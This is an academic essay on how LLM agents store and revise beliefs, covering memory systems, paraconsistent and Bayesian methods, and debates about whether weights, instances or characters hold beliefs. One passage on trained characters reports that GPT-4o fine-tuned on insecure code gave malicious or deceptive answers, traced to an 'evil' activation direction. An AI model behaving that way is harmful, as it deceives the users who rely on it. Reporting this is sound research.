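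The rules discard facts with a confidence below 0.3 and check the rest for conflicts. Some relations can have only one value at a time, such as where the user lives or works, and for these the latest value replaces the earlier one. Others can have several, so the system keeps the fact that the user knows Python when it learns that she also knows Go. When the user reports a loss, such as the death of her cat, the system withdraws the matching fact, in this case that she has a cat. It marks withdrawn facts as inactive instead of erasing them, so they can be restored later. Before the chatbot's next reply, the system adds a selection of the active facts to its prompt.

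This simple form of revision satisfies Success because new information about a single-valued relation overrides old information, however well supported the old information was. The design has no equivalent of Gärdenfors's ranking. Although Sultan and colleagues cite Doyle, their published data format cannot record that one fact depends on another. If the memory held both the user's address and her nearest airport, changing the address would leave the old airport in place.

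Sultan and colleagues' own example shows another weakness. The memory already records that a user works at Meta and lives in Menlo Park. She then says that she has just joined Google in Mountain View and that she knows Python and Go. The language model extracts the new job, the two programming languages and, with a confidence of 0.85, the claim that she *lives* in Mountain View. The rules then replace both the old employer and the old address. They present this as belief revision in practice. The rules worked as intended, but the language model had extracted a move that the user never mentioned. Menlo Park is only a few miles from Mountain View, so she could have changed jobs without moving.

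A rule can also introduce mistakes. To allow for variant spellings, the system treats two values as the same if they are at least 85% similar. The usual measure of similarity counts the letters that must be changed to turn one value into the other, and by that measure "Mill Road" and "Hill Road" are 89% similar. If a user moved from one to the other, the system would not register the change of address.

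### A memory with postulates

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, claims to prove that Kumiho, an implemented memory system, satisfies AGM postulates. Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of versions that cannot be changed, and a movable tag marks the current version. The agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions.

Suppose the memory records that a client prefers warm colours, and the client now asks for cool ones. Kumiho creates a new version with the cool preference, links it to the old one as its replacement and moves the tag to it. The old version remains in the history, so an auditor can find out what the agent believed earlier. Kumiho also records that the design of the client's palette depended on the colour preference. It can report that the palette may need review, but it leaves the decision to the agent, whereas Doyle's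 system would have withdrawn the conclusion automatically.

Park claims that these operations satisfy Relevance, a similar condition called Core-Retainment, and all the basic postulates for revision except Closure, which does not apply to a base. Park rejects Recovery. If a version contains three beliefs and the agent contracts by one of them, the agent removes the version's tag and loses all three. Adding that one belief back creates a new version that contains only that belief. Park argues that this is right because the system archives old beliefs rather than erasing them. Anyone who wants the earlier state can move the tag back, and the history will record the move.

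This argument has a problem when one version stores unrelated beliefs, such as that Ada is in Paris and that she is allergic to nuts. If the agent stops believing that she is in Paris, it also loses the belief about her allergy, which violates Relevance. Park acknowledges in the proof that restoring the second belief in such a case would not help to imply the first, but argues that the two are connected because the system stored them together. However, Relevance requires a logical connection, and there is none. Kumiho can avoid the problem by storing one belief per item, an option Park also describes. The system would then satisfy Relevance, but for simple facts like these it would also satisfy Recovery, because removing one fact and adding it back would leave everything as it was.

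Vacuity, which requires an agent to give up nothing when new information contradicts nothing it has stored, raises a similar difficulty. Park's logic treats every stored fact as independent of every other, so no two can contradict each other. This makes Consistency easy to prove, but it also means that "the client prefers cool colours" does not contradict "the client prefers warm colours". Kumiho still gives up "warm". It clearly should, because a client has one current preference, but Park acknowledges that the logic cannot express a rule of at most one preference per topic.

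Kumiho cannot repair the conflict about Ada either. Its formal base contains only particular facts, so it cannot apply a rule like "whoever is in Paris is in France". Even if the base contained that rule, the contraction procedure could not remove "Ada is in France", because it removes only beliefs that some version states explicitly, and this one follows only from the rule and "Ada is in Paris" together. Kumiho would therefore store "Ada is not in France" beside those two sentences, and the language model that read them would have to detect the conflict. Park chose this limit because checking everything that follows from a large store takes too much computation.

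Park leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary postulates. Proving that it does would require a ranking of beliefs, and Park doubts that one standard suits every kind of belief. The latest statement of a preference should probably rank above earlier ones, while the rank of a factual belief should depend on how much evidence supports it. The example of Pip the penguin showed the same difficulty for a ranking that always favours general rules.

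Park also ran 49 automated tests of the postulates, and Kumiho passed them all. In one case from actual use, a user said that her favourite colour was blue, then corrected this to black two days later. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue (score 4.70) above black (3.27). The agent had instructions to prefer the more recent memory, so the last step of the revision depended on a language model following them.

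### From language to formula

No postulate can stop an agent from storing the wrong sentence. Park says that the proofs apply only once a belief is in the graph, and that the agent's model decides how to write it there. The model might store the same preference under both "colour preference" and "palette taste". Extensionality requires equivalent information to have the same effect, but it can't help if the system doesn't recognise the two entries as equivalent. When the client changes her mind, the agent may update one entry and leave the other unchanged.

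Translation requires knowledge of the situation as well as of grammar. For Sultan and colleagues' memory system to handle "my cat died", the language model has to work out that the cat is Whiskers. If the user has two cats, the model may pick the wrong one, and the rules will then delete the record of a living cat.

The same thing could have gone wrong in the Ada example if she were in Paris, Texas. Both sentences in the agent's store came from true statements, and so did the news that she is not in France. The agent can restore consistency by deleting the sentence about Ada or the rule about Paris, but either deletion loses true information. The mistake was using one symbol for two cities. A person would probably ask which Paris was meant. AGM theory has no such step, because it takes the sentences as given and does not cover how they came to be written.

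A formal store therefore lets an agent that gives up one sentence reliably give up whatever depended on it, which a language model's weights do not. In these systems the language model, not the store, has to connect the sentences to the world, so doubts about whether the model understands what it reads also apply to what it writes in the store.

### What the benchmarks measure

Sultan and colleagues have not yet tested their memory system quantitatively. Park reports results for Kumiho on two benchmarks. One of them, LoCoMo, has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. On the 1,540 questions that have an answer to retrieve, Kumiho scored 0.447 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 0.40 for a rival, Mem0. The other 446 questions are designed to trick the system into inventing an answer, and Kumiho declined to answer 97.5% of them.

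LoCoMo-Plus is harder because the question shares almost no words with the memory it depends on. Someone who once decided to give up sugar might mention months later that she has been enjoying new desserts. Kumiho handled 93.3% of 401 such cases correctly, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The best published result for any other system was 45.7%.

Park took the rivals' scores from other publications and did not rerun their systems under the same conditions. According to Park's account of a private correspondence, the LoCoMo-Plus team repeated the test with Kumiho, using Park's set-up, and got a result in the mid-80s. That is several points below Park's own result but still far ahead of the rivals. Park also warns that language models helped produce the benchmark's questions, which may favour a system that uses similar models to prepare its memories.

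These scores provide little evidence about belief revision, because Park credits much of the improvement on LoCoMo-Plus to a step unrelated to the postulates. When Kumiho stores a memory, a language model generates descriptions of future situations in which it might matter, and the system indexes those too. For example, it might index a note about someone's lactose intolerance with a scene in which that person reads a restaurant menu carefully. An earlier version, which lacked this step and some related ones, scored 61.6% on 200 cases.

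Park attributes the refusals on LoCoMo to belief revision, arguing that the memory contains no invented information for the model to repeat. But language models write the summaries in the memory and can make mistakes in them. A model can also invent information even when it is given the right memory, as happened in 21 of Kumiho's 27 failures on LoCoMo-Plus.

Park acknowledges that LoCoMo's questions do not require a system to notice a contradiction or replace an old belief, and that the 49 tests of the postulates do not show whether revision improves an agent's behaviour. A better test would require an agent to revise a belief and then act on the revised belief. For example, a tester could tell an agent in January that Ada is in Paris and in March that she has left France, and then ask in April whether to send her post to the Paris address.

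## Storing contradictions and degrees of belief

The methods described so far try to remove contradictions. BeliefBank reverses one of the answers, and an agent that follows the AGM postulates gives up one of the sentences. This can lose information. If the council's website lists the Mill Road bridge as closed and a driver reports crossing it this morning, deleting either report hides the disagreement between the agent's sources. The store could instead keep both reports or record how probable the closure is.

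### Why one contradiction ruins classical inference

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose an agent's store contains both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". A program can then reason as follows.

1. The bridge is open. (Stored.)
2. The bridge is open or Ada is in Peru. (From 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. The bridge is not open. (Stored.)
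4. Ada is in Peru. (From 2 and 3, because one part must be true and the first is not.)

The same steps would prove that Ada is not in Peru, even though the store contains nothing about her. Logicians call this explosion, and a logic that prevents it is paraconsistent. Nuel Belnap described one in 1977 for computers that take information from several sources. His logic gives each statement one of four values, depending on the evidence the computer has received.

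| Value of "the bridge is open" | What the agent has received |
|---|---|
| True | A driver's report that she crossed it |
| False | The council's closure notice |
| Both | The report and the notice |
| Neither | No information about the bridge |

In Belnap's logic, step 4 fails. When "the bridge is open" has the value "both", there is evidence for the statements in steps 2 and 3, but none for "Ada is in Peru". The drawback is that the program can no longer rely on this pattern of inference anywhere. If it has stored that a parcel is in the van or at the depot, and then stores that the parcel is not in the van, it can no longer conclude by logic alone that the parcel is at the depot.

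An agent that records "both" need not believe a contradiction, because the value describes the agent's evidence. A person who has read the notice and heard from the driver can likewise acknowledge that the two conflict without making up her mind.

### Verifying and refuting

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the source of evidence for a reasoning program of this kind. The program asks the model about atomic statements, which contain no "and", "or", "not" or "all". It treats "Valium is not addictive" as atomic by using the single predicate "nonaddictive". It then sends two separate prompts, one asking whether the model can verify the statement and the other whether it can refute it. The program can repeat each prompt and take the majority answer.

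The result is a pair (*u*, *v*), where *u* records whether the model verified the statement and *v* whether it refuted it. The pair (true, false) corresponds to Belnap's "true", (false, true) to "false", (true, true) to "both" and (false, false) to "neither". In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The design also has a third entry for an unusable reply, but no model gave one in the main tests.

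The program evaluates compound statements from these pairs. Negating a statement swaps its *u* and *v*. The model's answers verify an "and" statement if they verify both parts, and refute it if they refute either. The program stores each pair and never repeats a question during a proof, since the new answer might differ.

In a sample session, a user entered "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is a human", and the program derived that Socrates is mortal. The user then entered "Socrates is a pig". GPT-4o could not verify this but could refute it, so the program recorded evidence against the statement alongside the user's assertion. The program reported one conflict, about the pig, and kept the conclusion that Socrates is mortal, whereas a classical prover would have treated the set of statements as impossible.

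### What the proofs guarantee

A proof system is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows from them. Allen and colleagues show that their logic's proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values of atomic statements. This is because logicians define "follows from" by considering every possible assignment of values to the atomic statements. A stored list of the model's answers is one such assignment, as long as each statement keeps the same pair throughout.

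The theorems would therefore still hold if coin tosses replaced the model's answers, provided that the program recorded each result and kept to it. They do not imply that the model's answers are true or that the model believes them. If GPT-4o had verified that opioids are not addictive, the program could have derived dangerous advice without making a logical mistake. Allen and colleagues say that their theorems do not concern the quality of the answers, which they test separately.

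The theorems also assume that the model understands the statement as the programmer meant it. "Addictive(valium)" works because both names are familiar words. A model can't tell which compound "Addictive(compound7)" refers to, so the right result is "neither".

### Accuracy, coverage and cost

Allen and colleagues tested the two prompts on 800 pairs of questions and proposed answers, half from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and half from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. They used three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones. The program gave a verdict only when the result was "true" or "false". Each score below is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect answers.

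| Questions and models | Score with two prompts | Share of cases given a verdict | Score with one prompt, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, small models | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA, small models | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

The gain of about six points is less impressive than it looks, because the single prompt had to give a verdict on every case, while the pair of prompts could skip more than 40% of them. Almost any sensible way of skipping hard cases should raise the score on the rest. A fairer comparison would let the single prompt skip the same number, for instance those on which its repeated answers disagreed. The pair of prompts also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long (36.7 seconds against 12.4 for the large models on GPQA).

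About 30% of the results were "both". Allen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge is contradictory, but the prompts may be partly responsible. A model that tends to follow instructions may produce support for a claim when asked to verify it and objections when asked to refute it. In one comparison on SimpleQA, GPT models gave "both" 59.0% of the time and almost never gave "neither", whereas Claude models gave "both" 19.6% of the time and "neither" 30.4%. GPT models probably haven't stored three times as many contradictions about the same facts, so the difference also suggests that the prompts play a part.

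The method was better at finding errors made by someone else. Allen and colleagues wrote a medical knowledge base of 228 statements, including some deliberately false rules, such as one implying that Valium is not addictive. The program derived 712 more statements and checked them with GPT-4o. It found 92 conflicts, 25 of them about opioids that the rules implied were not addictive, and could still reason about everything else. The run took almost 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

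A pharmacist could use such a list of conflicts to correct the rules. The list is less useful to an agent that has to act immediately, because "both" does not indicate whether to send the van over the bridge.

### Updating a probability

A store of probabilities can guide the choice. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes's rule updates them as follows:

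new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the bridge is closed, so its odds are 1 to 1 and its credence is 0.5. A driver then reports a closure. If such a report is three times as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, the odds become 3 to 1 and the credence 3/4, or 0.75. A traffic map then shows normal traffic on Mill Road, which is half as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and the credence to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The agent would reach the same credence if it received the evidence in the opposite order.

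If the ring road adds ten minutes and turning back at a closed bridge adds thirty, the agent should take the ring road, because a 0.6 probability that the bridge is closed makes the expected delay from trying it 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. But a single probability, unlike Belnap's values, doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. An agent may have a credence of 0.5 because it has heard nothing or because it has two strong reports that contradict each other.

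The rule also requires each piece of evidence to be independent of the others, apart from their common connection with the claim. If a second driver only repeats what she heard from the first, multiplying by three again would raise the odds from 3:1 to 9:1 without any new evidence.

### Probabilities that a program maintains

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, keep the probabilities outside the language model, in a conventional program that stores one for every possible hidden state of a task. After each action, the program first adjusts the probabilities for possible changes in the world, such as a crew reopening the bridge overnight, and then applies Bayes's rule to the new observation. An earlier version of the paper accidentally omitted the first step, which gives wrong probabilities whenever the hidden state can change. The language model chooses the next action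 from the current probabilities and is not given the history of actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder withhold the history because two histories can support the same probabilities but differ in wording, which might lead the model to choose different actions.

They tested the design on a simulated attack on a computer network and on a standard puzzle in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. They report better task results and more consistent decisions than the alternatives, which included an agent that described its uncertainty in ordinary language. They also report better calibration, which means that events given a probability of, say, 0.7 happen closer to 70% of the time. They prove that an agent using only the probabilities can do as well as any agent that sees the whole history, so hiding the history need not do harm. This does not guarantee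 that a language model will choose the best action.

The program must be given in advance the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, likewise write the rules by hand for three text-based games. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, their program starts by assigning equal probability to every place where a mug might be. When the agent finds a cupboard empty, the program divides that cupboard's probability among the remaining places and sets the cupboard's own to zero. If there were five places at first, two failed searches would raise the probability of each remaining place from 1/5 to 1/3.

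The language model decides when to query the program for the mug's location, and the program returns a ranked list. The model can also query the program to check whether a candidate action is possible. Kumar and colleagues found that access to the probabilities improved the agents' performance and complemented these checks. They used hand-written rules to test whether a good record of uncertainty would help at all, and left open how an agent could learn one.

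### Probabilities for debating agents

Nobody can write down in advance how likely every possible argument is. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, use a language model to judge what agents say to one another. Each agent has a stored probability, *b*, for one side of a question. A language model expresses that opinion in words. Another call to the model, the appraiser, reads the remark and returns a number *e* between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports that side. The program then updates each listener. Without the adjustment for forgetting, the rule is

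b′ = (1 − η)b + ηe

where η is smaller for more stubborn agents. An agent at 0.5 that hears a remark scored 0.9 moves to 0.58 if its stubbornness is set to 4, but only to 0.51 if it is set to 32.

Unlike multiplying odds, this rule makes an agent at 0.75 less confident when it hears a mild argument for its own side, scored 0.6. The rule counts the argument as 0.6 of a vote for that side and 0.4 of a vote against. Akbar and colleagues also give old evidence less weight over time. Without this, their groups drifted into near agreement even when some members were stubborn.

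They ran groups of 20 agents with four models. They could rank the stubbornness settings correctly every time from how the agents' opinions changed. But when agents with almost no stubbornness started from an average opinion of 0.50, the group ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The program applied the same rule each time, but the models had shifted opinions slightly in one direction when expressing or reading them, and the shifts accumulated.

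Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, store the arguments as well as a number. A language model extracts each argument from a message, and the model or a separate classifier gives it a strength *s* from 0 to 1. The program adds up

L = Σ ± ln(1 + sw)

with a plus for arguments in favour and a minus for arguments against. The weight *w* has one setting for the agent's opening arguments and another for those it hears later. *L* is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to it is the same as multiplying the odds. An argument of strength 0.8 with a weight of 0.5 has the effect of evidence that is 1.4 times likelier if the claim is true. When two arguments on the same side say nearly the same thing, the program counts only the stronger one, which stops an agent from becoming more certain through mere repetition.

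Yang and colleagues ran 150 debates between pairs of agents that started well apart on a scale from −1 to 1. After 15 rounds, their agents' expressed positions were 0.53 apart on average, compared with 1.12 for agents that were only told to reconsider. They also estimated the final opinions of 2,495 people from the arguments those people had received in online discussions. The typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 when assuming that nobody changed their mind. For the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments, the error was 0.395, compared with 0.718 under the same assumption, but nobody could have identified this group in advance.

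Yang and colleagues are careful about what this shows. They use "belief" to mean a number that their program computes with a rule they chose. The program then imposes that number on the language model, so the agents' positions change largely because of the program.

### Beliefs in words

A belief store can also express uncertainty in sentences. In ABBEL, a 2025 system described by Kumar and colleagues, an agent keeps a short summary of its situation in words and updates it after each observation. But such summaries usually give a single estimate, so a note that the mug is in the drawer, for example, may not indicate how confident the agent should be.

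Joykirat Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, address this with two models. One describes the current situation, including what is uncertain, and the other uses that description to choose an action. Singh and colleagues report that the descriptions became better calibrated as evidence accumulated during a task. No formula governs the updates, so this approach can cover situations for which nobody has a table of likelihoods. But when "possibly" becomes "probably", an engineer cannot check the change by calculation, whereas she can with the Belief-State Engine.

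### When keeping the latest value does as well

Pranav Singh's *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) presents a probabilistic memory called Nous and tests whether the probabilities make a difference. For each attribute of a person, Nous stores a distribution over possible values. For a user's employer, it might assign a probability of 0.87 to Sarvam AI, 0.08 to Google and 0.05 to "unknown". A language model extracts facts from conversations, and a program updates the distribution using Bayes's rule.

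Singh removed one component at a time and tested each resulting system on 385 questions from LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations that Park also used.

| Version of Nous | Correct according to a language model judge | Word overlap with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.62 | 36.77 |
| Keeps only the latest value as its current belief | 72.46 | 36.27 |
| Does not list earlier values | 66.58 | 35.39 |

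Keeping the latest value instead of applying Bayes's rule barely changed word overlap and slightly improved the judge's score. Singh explains that LoCoMo's questions rarely involve conflicting reports of different quality, and that Nous treated every report as equally reliable.

Nous's default settings made this outcome even more likely, because they set a report's reliability at 99%. Suppose the memory assigns a probability of 0.95 to a user's old employer and 0.05 to a new one, and the user then mentions the new one. The two probabilities become proportional to 0.95 × 0.01 and 0.05 × 0.99, so the new employer's probability rises to about 0.84. With updates this large, the memory will nearly always agree with the latest report.

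Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Belief Memory*. When they kept only the most likely conclusion about each attribute, their agent's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59.88% to 28.71%, and its F1 on LoCoMo fell from 42.38 to 22.58. However, they made the alternatives unavailable, while Singh's simplified version still listed the earlier values for the model that answered the questions. Together, the results suggest that an agent may benefit from keeping several possibilities even when precise probabilities add little.

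Singh then gave Nous an estimate of each statement's reliability, based on how confidently the speaker made it. On four kinds of artificial scenario with false or outdated statements, the new version was right every time. Keeping the latest value was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. But Singh had written these scenarios so that confident statements were usually true. In a fifth kind, where the true statement was hesitant and the false one confident, the new version was always wrong, and keeping the latest value was right 42% of the time.

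### Where the likelihoods come from

Confident wording can also make a false message seem reliable. When Singh wrote false messages in the style "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the language model rated their reliability at 0.96. Singh therefore sets a ceiling for each source, so that confident wording can't raise a web page's rating above the trust an engineer has assigned to web pages. With a ceiling of 0.2, even 50 false reports did not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones.

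This success depends on a questionable use of the reliability numbers. If there are only two possible values, a reliability of 0.2 means that a source is four times as likely to report a value when it is false as when it is true. Each repetition therefore counts as evidence against what the web page says. An uninformative source should have a reliability of 0.5. The same feature causes the drop in accuracy that Singh reports, from 100% to 54% on average, when true corrections came through a source with a ceiling of 0.3.

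The debating agents have a related problem, because Bayes's rule requires an estimate of how much likelier a remark would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Akbar and colleagues' appraiser instead estimates how strongly the remark supports the claim, and they corrected its overconfidence with 100 examples labelled by one person. The strength scores in *Belief Engine* can come from a classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality. Neither number is strictly a likelihood, because a skilled advocate can make a strong argument for either side.

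Two studies give an engineer reason to let a program do the multiplication rather than leave the whole update to the language model, though both tested models that are small by current standards. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden cause and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but they did not reliably use their inferences to make better predictions. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) found that Llama-3.1-70B made too little use of an opponent's actions in poker and neglected how common different hands are.

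The program also needs likelihoods, which an engineer could get from records for some claims. If drivers had reported a closure on 30% of the days when the bridge was closed and on 10% of the days when it was open, a report would have the three-to-one likelihood ratio used in the example. A language model would then only have to recognise that a message reports a closure, and people could check whether it did so correctly.

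## Who would hold the belief and answer for the statement

A woman pastes the council's notice into her conversation with an assistant, and the assistant tells her that the Mill Road bridge is closed. When she wonders whether the notice is out of date, the assistant points out that it is dated yesterday and repeats its answer. Meanwhile, in a separate conversation, her husband mentions that a colleague drove across the bridge an hour ago. The assistant tells him that the bridge is open, and defends this when he hesitates. The company that runs the assistant uses the same weights for both conversations.

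One person who did this would be lying or badly confused, but two people with different evidence could do it without either being at fault. Which comparison fits depends on what we count as the believer. The table lists the main candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | What it would believe about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained network, which is the same in both conversations | Both answers, or neither |
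| An instance | The network together with the text of one conversation | "Closed" in hers, "open" in his |
| A conversation thread | One conversation from start to finish, whichever models take part | "Closed" in hers, "open" in his |
| A trained character | The assistant, wherever it appears | Both answers, if it is a single individual |
| The larger system | The model with its software and memory | Whatever a shared memory contains |

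### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is playing a role. Beckmann and Butlin describe this account in *Where is the Mind?*: a model can produce a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. The characters appear and disappear with the text, and the model that produces them is very unlike a person. On this account, the model in the opening case doesn't contradict itself, because it is playing two assistants who have heard different things. An actress likewise doesn't contradict herself when she accuses a man of murder in one play and defends him in another.

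An actress has opinions of her own, but the role-play account leaves open whether a model has any. If the model has none, either the characters in the opening case believe something about the bridge or nobody does.

### Instances and threads

Chalmers thinks we are talking to something virtual that lasts longer than a performance. A website's shopping basket is virtual in the same way, since it keeps its contents whichever computers maintain it. We can't be talking to the weights, he argues, because they stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas whatever the woman is talking to has just learned about the notice. The same weights also behave so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits them all. He also rules out a particular machine, since several may serve one conversation and each handles many at once.

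A company may also switch from a fast model to a slower one partway through a conversation. Chalmers calls the resulting sequence of instances a "thread", in which each instance takes over the text from the one before. He identifies the speaker with the thread, so the woman talks to the same speaker throughout. Her thread quasi-believes that the bridge is closed and her husband's quasi-believes that it is open, but neither thread contradicts itself.

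Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching models during a conversation ends one mind and begins another. While a model processes text, it stores numbers for every token, and later tokens draw on these through attention. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token has 64,000 such links to the tokens before it. A second model cannot use the first one's numbers, so it has to process the whole transcript again. Suppose a model has written "His hunger" and its stored numbers encode a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The transcript doesn't contain that plan, so a replacement might end the line with "habit". Moving the conversation to another machine with the same weights causes much less disruption, because the new machine computes almost exactly the same numbers.

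This shows that a plan can disappear when one model replaces another. The belief about the bridge would probably survive, because the notice is in the transcript and the second model would very likely draw the same conclusion from it. Someone who attributes beliefs to predict behaviour would have little reason to count the second model as a new believer.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both instances and threads as candidates. He compares a chatbot's user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, linked only by the medical notes, and he calls the sense that somebody is there throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that two copies of a model are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate, who has the same memories and dispositions. Birch allows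 that a model might have momentary mental states, but on his view whatever told the woman that the bridge was closed was no longer there to defend the answer.

### Trained characters

Beckmann and Butlin think the role-play account underrates the characters that training makes stable. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits, much as other directions seem to correspond to truth. An accidental finding led to their discovery. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers traced the change to a direction for "evil" and could produce or suppress the behaviour by steering the model along it.

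Some characters change a model more deeply than others. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models convincingly played historical figures, their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, whereas the kind of training that makes a model malicious changed those representations more broadly. A probe of these representations might therefore help to distinguish a model that only talks like Charles Darwin from one that has come to treat different things as true.

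Beckmann and Butlin also tested what keeps a model in character. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, had come to speak as if it were a conscious being. Without changing the text, they shifted the numbers stored for the model's own earlier words towards those of an ordinary assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. Beckmann and Butlin call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a model stays in character partly by drawing on stored traces of its earlier words in character.

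Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of identifying a mind by its character. In one, a mind lasts as long as the same character speaks within a conversation. If the woman's assistant turned into the ghost in the machine, a new mind would take over, with access to the notice and everything the assistant had concluded from it. They admit this is a drawback, since people do not begin life with somebody else's memories.

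On the other view, a single mind speaks in every conversation where the assistant appears, so that mind believes both that the bridge is closed and that it is open. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind would have many branches, and that disagreement between two branches is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. In each case, different experiences explain the different beliefs.

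The comparison fails because a person who has changed her mind can usually remember what she thought before and why, whereas the woman's assistant has no access to her husband's conversation. Predicting what it will say about the bridge requires knowing which conversation it is in, so it is more useful here to attribute the belief to the instance or thread. A character that spans every conversation is a better candidate for holding beliefs that appear in nearly all of them, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

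### Characters that the user helps to produce

Keeling and Street agree with the role-play account that the model itself has no beliefs, but they think the character it plays may have them. They begin with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next line from the queen's desire for order at court. But he does not need to assume the queen has a mind, because he can predict the line equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. This explanation also works when Roberta plays the queen badly and Callum stops the game to complain.

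Keeling and Street find no counterpart to Roberta behind the assistant. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside such conversations a trained model behaves much like a base model, with no coherent psychology of its own. If so, the character's beliefs are the simplest explanation of what happens in the conversation, and they are real patterns by Dennett's standard.

Users might still be making up the thoughts they attribute to an assistant, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with a volleyball he calls Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine a second castaway who also tries to predict what Wilson will do by guessing what Wilson thinks. The two men would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

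On this account, the character's mind exists in the conversation, which the user and the model produce together. The weights contain only potential characters. The woman and her husband have therefore helped produce two characters with different beliefs. The same character can continue even if another model takes over halfway, provided the new model can carry it on faithfully. Keeling and Street compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man hands on to the next. A character can change gradually and remain the same character, but a prompt that overturns it all at once may replace it with a new one.

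The user's share in this is doubtful. A customer also influences what a shopkeeper says and may bring him news, but we don't conclude that the shopkeeper's beliefs exist partly in the conversation. The argument also depends on there being no Roberta beneath the role. If a model's representation of truth stays the same while it plays Darwin, there may be something beneath the role. Keeling and Street could answer that this is just the assistant, another character, which is more stable than the Darwin it plays.

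### The branching experiment

In the opening case, the two conversations contain different evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how far instances can diverge when they start with the same evidence. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on three kinds of case: games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf; patients who might have kidney disease; and the results of social science experiments.

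For each case, they had the model reason about the question five separate times, without telling it to settle on a number. They then asked repeatedly for a probability from the end of each passage of reasoning. With 30 cases of each kind and 25 answers per case, each model gave 750 answers per kind.

In the experiment, the passage that came before typically accounted for about half the variance in these answers. As an example of such a split, suppose there were only two passages, and the model answered 0.3 and 0.5 after one and 0.5 and 0.7 after the other. The average answers would be 0.4 and 0.6. Each average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, and each answer is 0.1 from the average for its passage, so the passage accounts for half the variance.

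Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions from its reported probabilities. Their predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when the decision and the report came after the same passage. But reports that came after a different passage about the same case generally still helped.

The results support treating each instance as having its own degrees of belief. Two instances can start with the same weights and evidence, reason differently by chance, and reach different opinions about who the werewolf is. The woman and her husband could have received opposite answers even if both had pasted in the same notice. The results also give some support for attributing beliefs to the model as a whole, since its instances tended to resemble one another.

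They do not show that an instance has a precise credence. The other half of the variation was among answers that followed exactly the same text, so an observer who knew the whole conversation still could not have predicted which number the model would give. People's estimates also vary from moment to moment. A sceptic could add that if a passage ends by calling one player the most likely werewolf, later answers may simply repeat that conclusion. That would not rule out belief, because people also rely on conclusions they have already reached without reasoning through them again.

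### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

The woman may care more about who will answer for the statement if it was wrong than about what believed the bridge was closed. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. If her neighbour asserts that the bridge is closed, he should be ready to give a reason when she asks, and to accept what follows, such as that the number 4 bus cannot be running over it. If he can do neither, he should take the statement back. She may repeat the statement to others and refer them to him if they doubt it.

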